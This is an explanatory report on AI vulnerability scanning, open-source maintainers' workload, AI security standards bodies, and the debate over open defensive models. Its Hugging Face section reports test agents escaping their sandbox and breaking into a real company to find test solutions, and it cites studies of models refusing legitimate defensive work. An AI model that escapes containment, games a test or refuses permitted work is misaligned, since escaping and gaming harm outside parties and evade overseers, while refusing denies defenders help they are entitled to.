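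VulnCheck also misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The company had counted many bugs more than once and reported some of them more than once. Repeat reports waste maintainers' time, but the duplicates don't show that anyone else found the flaws first. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern.

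An unfixed report is not necessarily a failure. More than half of the reported flaws entered the ledger after early September, so the 90 days may not have run out. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches and may have sent some of those reports earlier. Maintainers also patch some flaws without publishing a notice, and Anthropic has to search for those patches itself.

Other reports will never lead to a fix because they are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, six were minor vulnerabilities, nine were awaiting a decision, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Those 19 needed no fix, but someone still had to read them.

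That explanation is less flattering to Anthropic, which advertises that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are valid. The figure covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms examined, about 17 percent of the 37,966 the models have produced. It also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. Claude's severity ratings are even less reliable. Where Garrity could compare the two, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would struggle to decide what to fix first.

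The ledger also leaves out what companies fix in their own products. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release while testing Mythos Preview, more than VulnCheck's total for all of open source. Outsiders cannot check most such figures, but they suggest that the model helps most when paid engineers scan their own code.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger was overblown, because attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. But one would also expect low exploitation if defenders fixed the flaws in time, so the count doesn't show that the flaws were harmless.

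### Why maintainers carry the load

A company can patch its own copy of an open-source library, but everybody else stays exposed until the project's maintainers release a fix. The maintainers have to confirm the bug, find out whether an attacker can reach it, and repair it without breaking other programs that use the library. This work is the same whether the report came from Mythos, GPT-5.6-Cyber or an open-weight model on somebody's laptop. Their workload grows when dozens of companies scan the same popular project and send separate reports, a problem that Techzine described in June.

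Suppose a volunteer gets 12 reports a month and half of them are real. If each report takes two hours to check and each real flaw takes ten hours to repair, the month's work comes to 84 hours. A volunteer with 40 hours to spare falls 44 hours further behind every month. If an outside firm removes the six false reports first, the work drops to 72 hours, which is still 32 more than the volunteer has. These numbers are invented, but when repairs take much longer than checks, better filtering helps less than another engineer would.

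AI can draft the repairs, with mixed results so far. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used both labs' trusted-access programmes to have ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved, and few patches did. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. The researchers chose hard cases and both labs have released stronger models since, so simple repairs may go much better now. But a maintainer who accepted such patches without reading them could wrongly believe that a hole was closed.

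Companies fixing their own code have moved faster. In May Anthropic said that Claude Security had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. It attributed the speed largely to companies not having to wait for volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure. If that is right, the main shortage is of people who can review a fix and have the authority to accept it, and a stronger model won't solve that.

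Anthropic is short of reviewers too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that its models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In response, Anthropic launched a free service that sends a project reports as soon as a scan finishes, with no human check. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Those projects may learn of a dangerous flaw weeks earlier, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic didn't have enough people to do. Cornelißen noted that on 26 October curl began accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

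### What Akrites and OpenSSF do about it

Akrites tries to reduce both the number of vulnerability reports and the work of fixing the flaws. It is setting up a shared incident response team and one standard disclosure process for key projects, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Improve Open Source Vulnerability Response*. If two banks and an AI lab find the same flaw, the team could send the maintainer one report instead of three. Fixes go back to the project through its own procedures, so the maintainers keep control of their code.

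SecurityBrief US reported that Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody looks after. Trusted access doesn't solve that problem, because an abandoned package has no maintainer to read even a perfect report.

The founders of Akrites include AI labs and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, according to the Linux Foundation. Their participation matters because Akrites can prevent duplicate reports only if the organisations doing the scanning send their findings through it. Anthropic supports the project but runs its own disclosure process, so a maintainer could still receive reports from both.

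OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega mostly provide money and help. They share the $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March. The money came from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Alpha-Omega is also funding Akrites' launch and is working with Anthropic to help maintainers process reports.

The grants are small compared with the task. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, $12.5 million pays for about 62 years of work. The 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports would get less than five weeks each, and that doesn't account for reports from anyone else. The Atlantic Council calls the money "a genuine start" and recommends similar support for other bodies, such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund.

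### A hospital, a volunteer, a foreign government and a rival lab

A small hospital wouldn't have met Glasswing's 100-million-person test, but it can now apply for Defense Access. It should apply before an attack, because a two-day review is too slow during one. Direct access may not help it much, since most of its software comes from suppliers and it usually can't read or repair the code. A product that uses a restricted model to sort alerts would suit it better. It can also ask for a Daybreak subsidy, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access.

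A volunteer maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual, but one who contributes under a pseudonym would have to give Anthropic a government ID. The free scanning service accepts only established projects with many users or serious exposure to attack, and it suits those with time to spare. Overloaded volunteers who enrol could just get a longer list of problems, so help from an Akrites engineer would help them more.

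Some foreign governments and public bodies already have access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received it in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the newspaper's list of countries with new participants, which includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. All five are on good terms with the United States.

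A government testing team can apply for Red Team Access using its own evidence. For the top tier, however, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and applicants must describe what they can't do in the tier below. A foreign government that wants to test its power grid would therefore have to tell American officials which attacks it is worried about. A close ally might accept this, but other governments have good reason to prefer a model they can run themselves.

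Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were launch partners even though they develop rival models. OpenAI wasn't on the list, but it has a comparable programme of its own. A security company whose product competes with Claude Security is in a harder position, because it needs Anthropic's approval to use the model in its own service. When Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security in August, it said the model was "coming soon" to partners' tools. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons to start with a product it controlled, but this also gave its own product a head start.

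### Who decides, and whether they can appeal

The labs decide who gets access, with the US government involved in Anthropic's top tier. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Published tiers improve on lobbying because applicants can at least see what evidence they need. They also partly provide the wider access that the signatories of August's cyber-defence letter wanted.

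A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps an applicant who sent the wrong document, but it does little for an organisation that thinks Anthropic misjudged it, because Anthropic also decides on the new application.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could hear appeals long before it was ready to run the whole programme. The lab would still need to be able to suspend an account immediately if it saw signs of an attack, but an outside panel could review the suspension within days and decide disputes over eligibility, including those where the applicant competes with the lab.

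## How these groups set standards and who controls them

Labs write the terms of access to their own models, but rules meant for many companies, such as how to confine an agent during a test, usually come from groups. These groups differ in who may write rules and who can block them. They also produce several kinds of documents that people loosely call standards.

### Four kinds of standard

A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has adopted through a documented consensus process. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do it in Europe. Most formal standards are voluntary, but a law can refer to one. A company that ignores the standard must then find another way to prove that its product complies with the law.

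The members of a consortium write its specifications under the group's own rules. A specification should be precise enough for an outsider to check whether a product follows it. Companies mostly follow these specifications because a contract requires it. For example, a bank could insist that its suppliers' agents identify themselves with SPIFFE.

The advice in a best-practice paper may be too general to test, and a company can claim to follow it without changing anything. These papers matter most when a large buyer copies the advice into its purchasing questionnaire.

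A de facto standard is whatever most people already use, and convenience is the main reason to follow it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, became one within a year of its release. By December 2025, developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic created MCP, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it too. No law required them to, but supporting MCP let a chatbot use about 10,000 active servers that other people had built.

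### One rule, three routes

Suppose an engineer at a small software company wants a rule that an agent under test may contact only approved addresses. Such a rule might have prevented the incident in which Anthropic's models attacked real targets during evaluations.

At the Open Secure AI Alliance, she would start with the request for comments on SAFE, the proposed incident exchange. Virtualization & Cloud Review reported that the draft already includes approved lists of targets among its possible recommendations. Anyone can read the text on GitHub and propose a change, but the Alliance has published no rule on who accepts changes, when comments close or what vote would adopt the draft. Whoever controls the GitHub repository can block her change by ignoring it. The Linux Foundation says that no single vendor should control SAFE's findings, but this applies to the finished exchange and not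 to how the draft is approved.

At the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a contributor interested in agent security would go to the workstream on secure design patterns for agents, one of four that CoSAI runs. Anyone can comment. But OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), which apply because CoSAI is an OASIS project, require her to sign a contributor agreement before the maintainers accept substantial text from her. If she is acting for her employer, it must sign one too.

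The workstreams mostly use lazy consensus, in which silence counts as agreement. Under the rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted in August of that year and updated in October 2025, contributors should allow at least seven working days for comments on major changes. Finished work goes through a five-day review and needs a majority of the technical steering committee, after which the governing board has three to five days to object. OASIS also requires 14 days' notice before the board decides on an official release. A finished document could therefore become official about 17 days after the notice, if nothing else delayed it.

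That would make it a release. To become a Project Specification, it would need a special majority of the board. OASIS's *Special Majority* requires at least two-thirds of the voting members to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no. On a board with 40 voting members, that is at least 27 votes in favour and no more than 10 against. Eleven opponents could block the rule, and so could 14 members who didn't vote. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need eight allies to stop it by voting no.

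The specification could then become an OASIS Standard, but only after the board had received three statements from people who had used it. This requirement makes it harder to standardise an idea that nobody has tried. Another special majority would then nominate the specification, and OASIS would put it through public review and seek its members' consent.

Only frontier labs can join the Frontier Model Forum, so the engineer has no formal way to propose anything there. Her best chance would be to persuade a specialist at a member company. The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports when they are finished, and it isn't known to publish drafts or the rules for approving them. Its six members compete with each other and would probably not let it publish advice that one of them strongly opposed. The Forum's advantage is that members can discuss how they really test unreleased models,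 which they might refuse to do on a public mailing list.

| | Alliance request for comments | CoSAI workstream | Forum brief or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Anyone | Anyone, with a signed agreement for substantial text | Forum staff and member firms |
| Who votes | No published rule | Steering committee, then the board | No published rule |
| Who can block | Whoever controls the repository | For a specification, more than a quarter of the board | Probably any determined member |
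| Are drafts public? | Yes | Yes | Not normally |

CoSAI gives the engineer the best-defined route. The Alliance may be quicker while its rules are still informal, but a contributor who loses an argument there has no published procedure to rely on.

### How to test a claim of neutrality

A group can call itself neutral because its host doesn't sell competing products, even if one company makes most of the decisions. Outsiders can judge neutrality better by checking five other signs.

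A published charter should set the group's purpose and scope and the process for changing them. At OASIS, a project's board can clarify or narrow its scope but can't widen it. A company that joins CoSAI to work on model theft therefore needn't worry that the other sponsors will later vote to set rules for the opinions in its chatbot's output.

Anyone may copy a project's open-source code, but the trademark owner decides which version can use the project's name. OASIS must own any trademark in a project's name unless its board approves another arrangement.

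Voting rules should cover corporate families as well as single companies. CoSAI limits each legal entity to one voting seat on its steering committee. But Google and its subsidiary Wiz both joined as founders, and the rule wouldn't stop each from taking a seat if Wiz is still a separate legal entity.

CoSAI charges premier sponsors $70,000 a year and companies with fewer than ten employees $2,600, but each gets one vote on the governing board. Premier sponsors also get a place on the steering committee, which oversees the technical work.

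The last sign is whether members can copy the work and leave. That right limits a dominant company's power, because the others can continue without it. Patents could make the right useless, so OASIS makes board members promise not to enforce patents essential to a specification they helped approve. A member that leaves is still bound by the promise for anything approved more than a week before its departure.

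Copying works less well for SAFE because unhappy members could take the reporting form and the detection rules with them, but not other companies' confidential incident reports. The longer the exchange ran, the more valuable those reports would become and the harder it would be to start a rival. Good voting rules therefore matter more for SAFE than an open licence.

### Why closed labs joined two open bodies

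OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped found both CoSAI and the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that supports open projects for AI agents. Neither body asks them to release their model weights.

CoSAI's scope also protects its members' control over their products. Its charter covers attacks on AI systems but leaves out hallucinations, bias, abusive content and the writing of malware or phishing messages (CoSAI, 2024). A lab can therefore help write rules against tampering with models without giving its rivals a say in what its own models refuse. Members also decide which of their existing work to contribute. Under the charter, for example, Google's Secure AI Framework remains separate unless Google chooses to offer parts of it.

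The labs also have real influence there. Google and Cisco representatives chair the governing board, and IBM and Anthropic representatives chair the steering committee. No single company can easily take over, but each founder can watch the work closely and object early.

The Agentic AI Foundation began on 9 December 2025 with MCP from Anthropic, the agent goose from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. Its eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block and Anthropic thought one shared foundation would be stronger than two separate ones, and that the companies wanted to "make a market". More people have reason to build a tool if it works with every major chatbot, which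 benefits all the companies that sell chatbots.

Money buys much more power at the Agentic AI Foundation than at CoSAI. The foundation's *Members* lists a guaranteed board seat for $350,000 a year, but only for eight platinum members, and all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 a year and elect someone to a shared seat. In February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members. At list prices, those 18 would pay $3.6 million a year for a share of one seat, more than the $2.8 million that the platinum members would pay for eight seats.

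A company with 300 employees would pay $10,000 for silver membership if it already belonged to the Linux Foundation, or $20,000 if it didn't. Silver members can join working groups but have no guaranteed seat on the board. At CoSAI, the same company would pay $12,500 and get a full vote.

The technical committee, which reviews new projects, also has one representative from each platinum member. David Nalley (2026), who works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the board, says in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that anyone can watch the committee's meetings, held every two weeks. Outsiders can therefore see how the committee decides, but they can't vote.

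The board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project makes its own technical decisions. This mattered for MCP because Anthropic could donate it without handing the design to a committee of competitors. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* says that the protocol's governance will stay the same.

That governance gives two people a lot of power. The Model Context Protocol's published rules let its lead maintainers veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers who steer the specification. Only the leads can propose changes to these rules, which then need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. In December 2026, the leads were David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Nalley identified Soria Parra as an Anthropic employee in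 February, and Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026) identified Delimarsky as one in April.

The maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat among them. The core group includes people from Amazon and OpenAI. But if both lead maintainers still work for Anthropic, its employees can block any change to a protocol its rivals depend on.

The rivals accepted this partly because they were already using MCP and could see how the maintainers behaved. They can also legally copy the protocol, since its code and specification are under the Apache licence. A copy would be hard to establish because the owners of thousands of servers would have to support it, but the threat gives the leads a reason to act fairly. Other companies' engineers can also gain influence by working on the protocol, as Clare Liguori of Amazon did when she joined the core group in April.

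Nalley says the new foundation made cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic possible. In January the two companies helped launch an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a chat. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code adopted it. But OpenAI had supported MCP before the donation, so the foundation can't be the reason the two companies began to cooperate, though it may have made them more willing to design something together.

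### The Alliance before and after its move

NVIDIA launched the Alliance in July without a published charter, board or voting rules. The Linux Foundation was a partner from the start but didn't yet run the group. It said its role was to provide a neutral place for competitors to work together. Alan Shimel, who heads the technology publisher Techstrong, wrote at the time that the project needed one neutral home. When the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" for one company to direct such a group and asked why NVIDIA hadn't gone there in the first place.

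The Linux Foundation (2026) followed its announcement of 2 September with a press release on 14 September. Companies now enrol in the Open Secure AI Alliance through the foundation's own system. The alliance's site carries the foundation's copyright notice and links to its trademark policy, so the foundation probably controls the name. NVIDIA started the project, but that alone no longer allows it to change the site or admit members.

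In early September the Alliance's site had no charter, list of dues or names of board members, and the Alliance isn't known to have published any of these since. Outsiders can't tell whether NVIDIA has a permanent seat, whether members vote, or who could remove the people in charge of the SAFE draft.

| Sign | Alliance, July 2026 | Alliance since September 2026 | CoSAI | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
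|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published charter or rules | No | None known | Yes | Yes, for MCP |
| Control of the name | Not published; NVIDIA led the launch | Probably the Linux Foundation | OASIS, unless its board approves otherwise | LF Projects, for MCP |
| Votes | No published rule | No published rule | One per sponsor on the board | Eight platinum seats and a shared gold seat; MCP's leads have a veto |
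| Annual dues | None listed | None listed | $1,300 to $70,000 | Free to $350,000, plus Linux Foundation membership for companies |
| Right to copy the work | Tool by tool | Tool by tool | Yes | Yes, for MCP |

Vaughan-Nichols expects the move to make companies more willing to contribute, since they will no longer seem to be joining an NVIDIA project. That is plausible, but Linux Foundation projects differ in who makes the decisions. In MCP, two individuals have a veto, while in the Agentic AI Foundation, eight companies hold most of the board. The Open Source Security Foundation's technical work is "open to anyone, regardless of membership", according to OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023). The Alliance could adopt any of these arrangements.

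The move also left control of most of the tools unchanged. NVIDIA still leads OpenShell and NOOA, so it can decide which outside changes to accept, whatever the Alliance's charter turns out to contain.

A company considering membership may be able to see more than the public can. The Confidential Computing Consortium, another Linux Foundation project, attaches its charter to the agreement that new members sign, and its board can amend the charter with the foundation's approval. An applicant to the Alliance should ask for the equivalent document and check who can change it. If none exists yet, early members have an unusually good chance to influence its terms.

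The Alliance also differs from CoSAI and the Agentic AI Foundation in taking a public position on model weights. On its site, it calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". A closed lab that joined would lend its name to that claim as well as help with tools. This could explain why Anthropic has stayed out, but it is a weaker explanation for Google and OpenAI, since both signed July's open-weights letter.

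### Why there are so many groups

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a company that wants people to adopt its technology and can choose which standards body to ask for an endorsement. A body that favours the company is likely to approve the technology, but its approval won't impress sceptical users. A stricter body's approval is more convincing, but that body may reject the technology or demand concessions, such as cheaper patent licences. The company therefore looks for the friendliest body that users will still believe.

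A simplified version of their argument uses a little algebra. Suppose a draft rule looks costly to users, so its visible value to them, *a*, is zero or below. It also has a hidden quality, *b*, which only the standards body can judge and which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. The body approves the draft if *a* + *b* is at least −*k*, so a larger *k* means a more lenient body. Among approved drafts, the average of *b* is (10 − *k* − *a*) / 2. Users adopt the rule if *a* plus this average is at least zero, which works out as

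*k* ≤ 10 + *a*.

If the draft looks slightly unfavorable to users (*a* = −2), they will trust a body with a leniency of up to 8. If it looks very unfavorable (*a* = −8), they will trust only a strict body, with a leniency of 2 or less.

This fits the cases above fairly well. MCP was obviously useful before Anthropic donated it, so Anthropic could choose a home that left the lead maintainers in charge. SAFE asks companies to report their own failures in return for benefits that nobody has seen yet, so NVIDIA and its partners need a much more credible organization to back it. Moving the Alliance to the Linux Foundation was a step in that direction.

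The Linux Foundation is an imperfect fit because it mostly provides a legal home and doesn't judge whether a design is good. Model Context Protocol maintainers say the foundation won't dictate their technical direction. Users can infer something about how a project is run from the foundation's name, but an OASIS ballot or an ISO review is closer to the endorsement Lerner and Tirole had in mind.

Forum shopping also produces overlapping rules. CoSAI has a workstream on agents, the Agentic AI Foundation has working groups on security, identity and the tracing of agents' actions, and the Alliance has its own account of the layers that need protecting. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) created another body, the Appia Foundation, to turn global AI standards into criteria that assessors can test. CoSAI promises in its charter to avoid duplicating the work of OpenSSF, the Frontier Model Forum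 and others, but leaves the details to individual working groups.

The burden falls on companies that have to answer to several groups. Suppose four groups each publish a checklist of 100 questions, and 60 questions are the same on every list except for their wording. A supplier has to write 400 answers. If the groups agreed on one wording for the shared questions, the supplier would write 60 answers once and 40 more for each group, or 220 in total. A large cloud provider can handle the extra 180 answers much more easily than the engineer's small company can.

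Some rivalry between the groups is still useful. If one company dominates a group or the group works too slowly, others can take a better draft elsewhere. Nobody yet knows the best way to control an agent, so a single early standard could spread a bad idea. The groups could agree on wording for the questions and keep most of this benefit, because each could still recommend different answers. The Linux Foundation is well placed to arrange this, since it hosts three of the four groups.

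### How drafts reach NIST and European standards bodies

NIST, the US standards institute, writes guidance that has no legal force by itself. Industry groups influence it by commenting on drafts, speaking at workshops and publishing material that NIST can cite. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, for example, lists related industry documents beside its recommended practices. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to make software suppliers attest that they followed practices from the framework, which turned voluntary advice into a condition of selling to the government. The office withdrew the requirement in January 2026. NIST also influences the industry groups, and CoSAI's workstream on software supply chains builds on the same framework.

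Since 1996, US law has also required agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. Under government policy, the process for setting these standards should be open and balance different interests, with due process, a way to appeal and general agreement. A CoSAI specification would have a good case for meeting these conditions and the Forum's papers a weak one, although NIST can still learn from the papers. The SAFE draft would be hard to assess until the Alliance publishes its procedures.

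In Europe, harmonised standards, which CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request, have the strongest legal status. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU's AI Act uses this system. A consortium can't give its own specification that status, but its members can bring the text to a European committee through national standards bodies, or join ETSI directly.

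They can also go through an international body first. CoSAI's sponsors decide when to submit work to ISO, IEC or the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. The Linux Foundation did this with SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, which became an ISO standard in 2021. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones, although an ISO standard doesn't automatically satisfy EU law.

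The European Commission can approve a consortium's specification for use in government contracts if the group's process was open and transparent. It did so in 2014 for Universal Business Language, an OASIS format for electronic invoices and orders. It could also approve a CoSAI specification for agents, and a hospital could then name it in a tender without waiting for a harmonised standard.

Agreeing on new text is usually the slowest part of setting a standard, so a mature draft can move quickly. The British government published a voluntary code for AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. The engineer's rule about approved addresses would have the best chance of moving as quickly if several companies had already tested it and written down exactly how to check it.

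## The argument that defenders need tools they can inspect and run themselves

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance argue that a company under attack needs AI it controls, and they usually cite the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. In steps, the argument is:

1. During an attack, defenders have to work fast, often on data they can't safely share.
2. A closed model on somebody else's servers may refuse the work, go down or expose the data.
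3. A tool that defenders run on their own machines avoids these problems.
4. Critical defences should therefore be open.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because running a tool locally is different from having an open one. A company can run closed software in its own building, and many people use open-weight models on rented servers. The argument also has to show either that openness is the only practical way to get local control or that it has a further benefit, such as inspection by outsiders.

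### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Agents running on the two models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

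- **8 July:** The agents reach the public internet.
- **11 July:** They enter Hugging Face's production systems.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts off their access, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it without knowing whose models were responsible.
- **19 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate odd activity on its own network.
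- **20 July:** OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials, contacts the company and makes the connection.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its models' role.

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

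Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and they helped it spot the attack. But the system didn't rank the alert as urgent or page the on-call staff, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, which *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes. OpenAI missed a chance too. On 27 June its monitoring had flagged agents misbehaving in the same kind of test, but its on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. Neither failure involved a model refusing to help.

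Hugging Face tried to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face didn't name the providers. Fortune (2026) describes a single model from a leading US company.

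Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on its own infrastructure. The company used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect. The company sent none of the attack data to an outside model provider.

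The case is weak evidence that a local model stopped an attack, though it is good evidence that one rescued an investigation. NVIDIA says Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to "contain the intrusion", and Red Hat says open-weight models drove the "actual mitigations and protections". But in its own disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 only with the forensic analysis, and describes closing the security hole, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials without crediting any model.

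Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than the Alliance did. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days later, was a practical guide for companies based on this advice. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue went further, saying on X that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones" (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026).

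Supporters of open models often add that criminals face no such restrictions, which may be true, but this case doesn't show it. The attacking models belonged to a closed lab that had reduced their safeguards for a test, and were neither open-weight nor jailbroken. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also points out that the companies' accounts don't show that publishing model weights would have prevented the intrusion.

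### How often models refuse defensive work

AI models often refuse legitimate security work, though how often depends on the task and the model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 percent. That count includes vague answers that avoided useful detail.

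The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3 percent about analysing malware and 18.9 percent about responding to incidents. They refused no requests for log analysis, which is what Hugging Face was doing. The contents of Hugging Face's log probably explain why it was refused. In the competition, models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the others.

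The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that said the work was authorised and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when asking for sensitive help, so the researchers also tested the first group of prompts with the claim removed. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the claim itself seems to have made the models more likely to refuse, which makes some sense because an attacker can make the same claim.

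The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which all date from 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. Llama, the open-weight model, still refused 6.6 percent of its prompts. Running a model locally removes the provider's filters but not the refusals its developer trained into it.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models on 430 known vulnerabilities. For each one, the researchers asked the models to analyse the code, write a proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker, from 1 to 4. The researchers classed requests for analysis and for proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

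Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models hardly refused anything, safe or risky. Out of 1,290 requests each, GLM 5.3 refused none, a DeepSeek model five and a MiMo model ten.

Defenders would have very different experiences with the closed models at the two ends of that range. GPT-6 Astra, at 28 percent, refused every request for a proof of concept but only five of the 430 requests for analysis. It will usually explain a flaw but not demonstrate it, which could be a deliberate policy. Claude Opus 5.5, at 62 percent, also refused about half of the requests for analysis, so it would often refuse to help a company check its own code.

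The boundary between safe and risky is uncertain. When two experts rated the same proof of concept, they agreed on which side it fell only 82 percent of the time. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) similarly found no consensus about what models should refuse. A lab will therefore refuse some legitimate requests even if it tries hard not to.

A model that never refuses is useful only if it can do the work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack, searches a company's logs and writes a rule to detect the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLM 5.2 scored 0.66, close to GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.68 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.69. The newer GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, at 0.74, although the researchers regard the leading models as roughly tied.

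One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a smaller company, without racks of expensive processors, could have done the same. The test suggests this might be possible, because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B also scored 0.68. At one byte per parameter, its 27 billion parameters need about 27 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end graphics card can provide. But writing detection rules is a different task from reconstructing an intrusion, so a company should first try the model on one of its own past incidents.

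### Whether trusted access would have been enough

If Hugging Face had joined a trusted access programme before the attack, it could probably have analysed its log with a closed model. Saebo and colleagues found that 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals came from the provider, which either blocked the request with a filter or switched it to another model. A provider can relax a filter for an approved account without retraining the model. Approval also gives the provider better evidence that a user is a legitimate defender than a sentence in a prompt does. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July.

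Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told reporters at the time that US labs should control who gets which abilities rather than simply remove their guardrails.

Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have had to send an outside company a log that referred to Hugging Face's credentials. If it had chosen an OpenAI model, it would have given evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, before either company knew about the connection. That might have helped OpenAI discover its models' involvement sooner, but few victims would want to share evidence with a suspect. Also, a company that disconnects its network to stop an attack can't reach a hosted model.

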